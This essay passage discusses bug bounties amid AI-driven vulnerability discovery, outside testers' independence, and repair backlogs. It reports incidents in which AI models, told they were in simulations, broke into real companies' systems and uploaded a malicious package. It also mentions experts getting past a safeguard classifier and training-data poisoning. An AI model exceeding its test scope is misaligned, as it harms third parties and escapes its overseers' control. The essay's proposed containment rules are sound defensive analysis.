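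Automation has taken over some of the work bounty hunters used to do. Keverenge reports that Google's PageBreak agent found more than 500 cross-site scripting flaws in Google's own web applications. These flaws let an attacker run code in another person's browser. At the July 2024 rates, outsiders could have earned from $100,000 to $10 million for 500 such flaws, depending on which applications were affected.

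OpenAI is investing in both outside testers and automated bug-finding. In its Defense Factory, engineers use the company's models to find and reproduce flaws and to test fixes, according to Pogorelec. OpenAI describes its bounty as a complement to that work, and it raised its rewards for outsiders in November. It would have had little reason to raise them if it thought its models could find everything. The Hacktron break-in is a good example of what outsiders can contribute, since OpenAI's staff had their own models and had still left the route open.

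In *AI Won't Make Bug Bounty Hunters Obsolete. It Makes Them Indispensable* (2026), HackerOne's chief executive, Kara Sprague, argues that hunters who all use the same AI models will share the same blind spots. HackerOne makes money from human hunters, but the argument is sound. If a model misses 20% of flaws, five people who use it in the same way will still miss about 20%, whereas if their mistakes were independent, all five would miss a given flaw only 0.03% of the time. Real testers fall in between, because they choose different targets and give the model different instructions.

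People and automation also seem to work best together when looking for flaws in a model's safeguards. For example, experts with automated tools beat Anthropic's two-stage classifier.

### Independence without extra skill

An outsider may be worth having even with the same AI tools as a company's own security team and no more skill in using them. Employees scan the systems they know about, while an outsider may scan a server that everyone inside has forgotten. An outsider who is free to publish also gives the company a deadline, whereas managers can indefinitely postpone acting on an internal finding.

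Companies that are overwhelmed with bug reports have a reason to rate findings as less severe. As reports piled up, curl raised its standard for what counts as even a minor vulnerability. Stenberg's explanation is reasonable, since many of the new reports involve combinations of settings that nobody is likely to use. Since October 26, curl has handled reports of low and medium severity in public, so anyone can check his judgment. If an AI company made the same change privately, its customers would have to trust its judgment.

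An AI company also has reason not to rely only on its own model, because if an attacker had poisoned the training data, the model might miss the flaw the attacker planned to use. Running another developer's model on the same code would reduce this risk, and having an outsider choose that model without consulting the company would reduce it further.

An outside tester's independence is worth much less if the tester has signed a permanent NDA or depends on the company for future work. A tester who runs the same model on the same code with the same instructions as the company adds little more than a second run would.

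### When an automated tester leaves its scope

Automated testers can also attack systems that nobody meant them to touch, as Claude models did in four incidents Anthropic disclosed between July 30 and September 9, 2026. The models had been told they were in a simulation. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In its September assessment, Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

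Meta and Google had similar incidents, and both confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems (CNN, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, August 2026; The Indian Express, *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*, September 2026).

Such accidents are rare in any single test. Anthropic's first search found about one in every 47,000 runs. But automated tests are easy to repeat, and a million runs at that rate would produce about 21 accidents. Another company's rate could be very different, because it depends on how many test environments have an open route to the internet.

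A person who stumbled on a real company's records would usually stop and call someone, and ordinary rules of engagement rely on that. Rules for an AI tester need to work even if the model carries on:

- The test network blocks every connection outside the agreed scope, whatever the model's instructions say.
- Before each run, someone checks from inside the network that the block works.
- The model has orders to stop if a system appears to be real, and nobody tells it that everything is simulated without checking.
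- A named person watches the run and can cut it off.
- The contract states who will warn an outside company if something goes wrong, and how quickly.

A strict block prevents the tester from following an attack through a supplier, as the Hacktron researchers did, unless the supplier has agreed to be in scope.

Bounty hunters also need clear rules because many now use AI agents, and a company's safe harbor would not protect a hunter whose agent strayed into someone else's systems. GitHub already holds researchers accountable for the accuracy of reports they write with AI. Bounty rules should make them equally responsible for which systems their agents access.

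### Why fixing is now the bottleneck

HackerOne's Internet Bug Bounty, which had rewarded flaws found in widely used open-source software since 2013, stopped taking new submissions on March 27, 2026. Security Affairs attributed the pause to an overwhelming number of AI-generated reports, but HackerOne said discoveries had outgrown projects' capacity to repair them. The program had paid 80% of each reward to the finder and 20% to the project. That split makes less sense when an AI tool can find a flaw in much less time than a volunteer needs to repair it.

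For each real vulnerability, curl's team confirms the problem, judges its severity, writes a fix, works out which versions it affects, publishes an advisory and discusses all of this with the finder. AI tools can draft fixes, but most drafts from Anthropic's scanner needed human work. When Stenberg wrote about the 45 reports, 11 of the bugs were still pending.

The pressure led curl to stop taking vulnerability reports for all of July. *What the bliss taught us* (daniel.haxx.se, 2026) describes a rested team and no emergencies, though Stenberg could not yet know whether attackers had benefited. The backlog he feared never arrived. In his *Daniel's week* email of August 8, 2026, he counted seven reports in the first week after the break, one of which was a real, low-severity flaw. An AI company shouldn't copy this pause, because a report about an open route to its weights can't wait a month.

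Curl's decision to handle less serious flaws in public would also work badly for an AI company. It lets volunteers share the work, but gives attackers more time to use each flaw before a release fixes it. Outsiders can't repair an AI company's private servers, so the company would take the risk without getting the help.

Large companies may have the same problem. GrapheneOS, which develops a security-focused version of Android, says that Google is "completely overwhelmed" by flaws that AI models have found inside and outside the company, and that this affects how Google delivers Android fixes. This is an outsider's view, so it deserves some caution.

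Suppose, in another invented case, that a team can repair 30 flaws a month and receives reports of 25. If AI tools double the number of reports to 50, the backlog grows by 20 a month and reaches 240 after a year. A team that handled reports in the order they arrived would then take eight months to reach a new one. Paying for more testing would lengthen that wait, but adding an engineer who could repair five more flaws a month would slow the backlog's growth by a quarter.

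The team should repair the most serious flaws first. But 240 minor flaws form 28,680 possible pairs, and an attacker with the same AI tools can search those pairs for one that gives access to something important.
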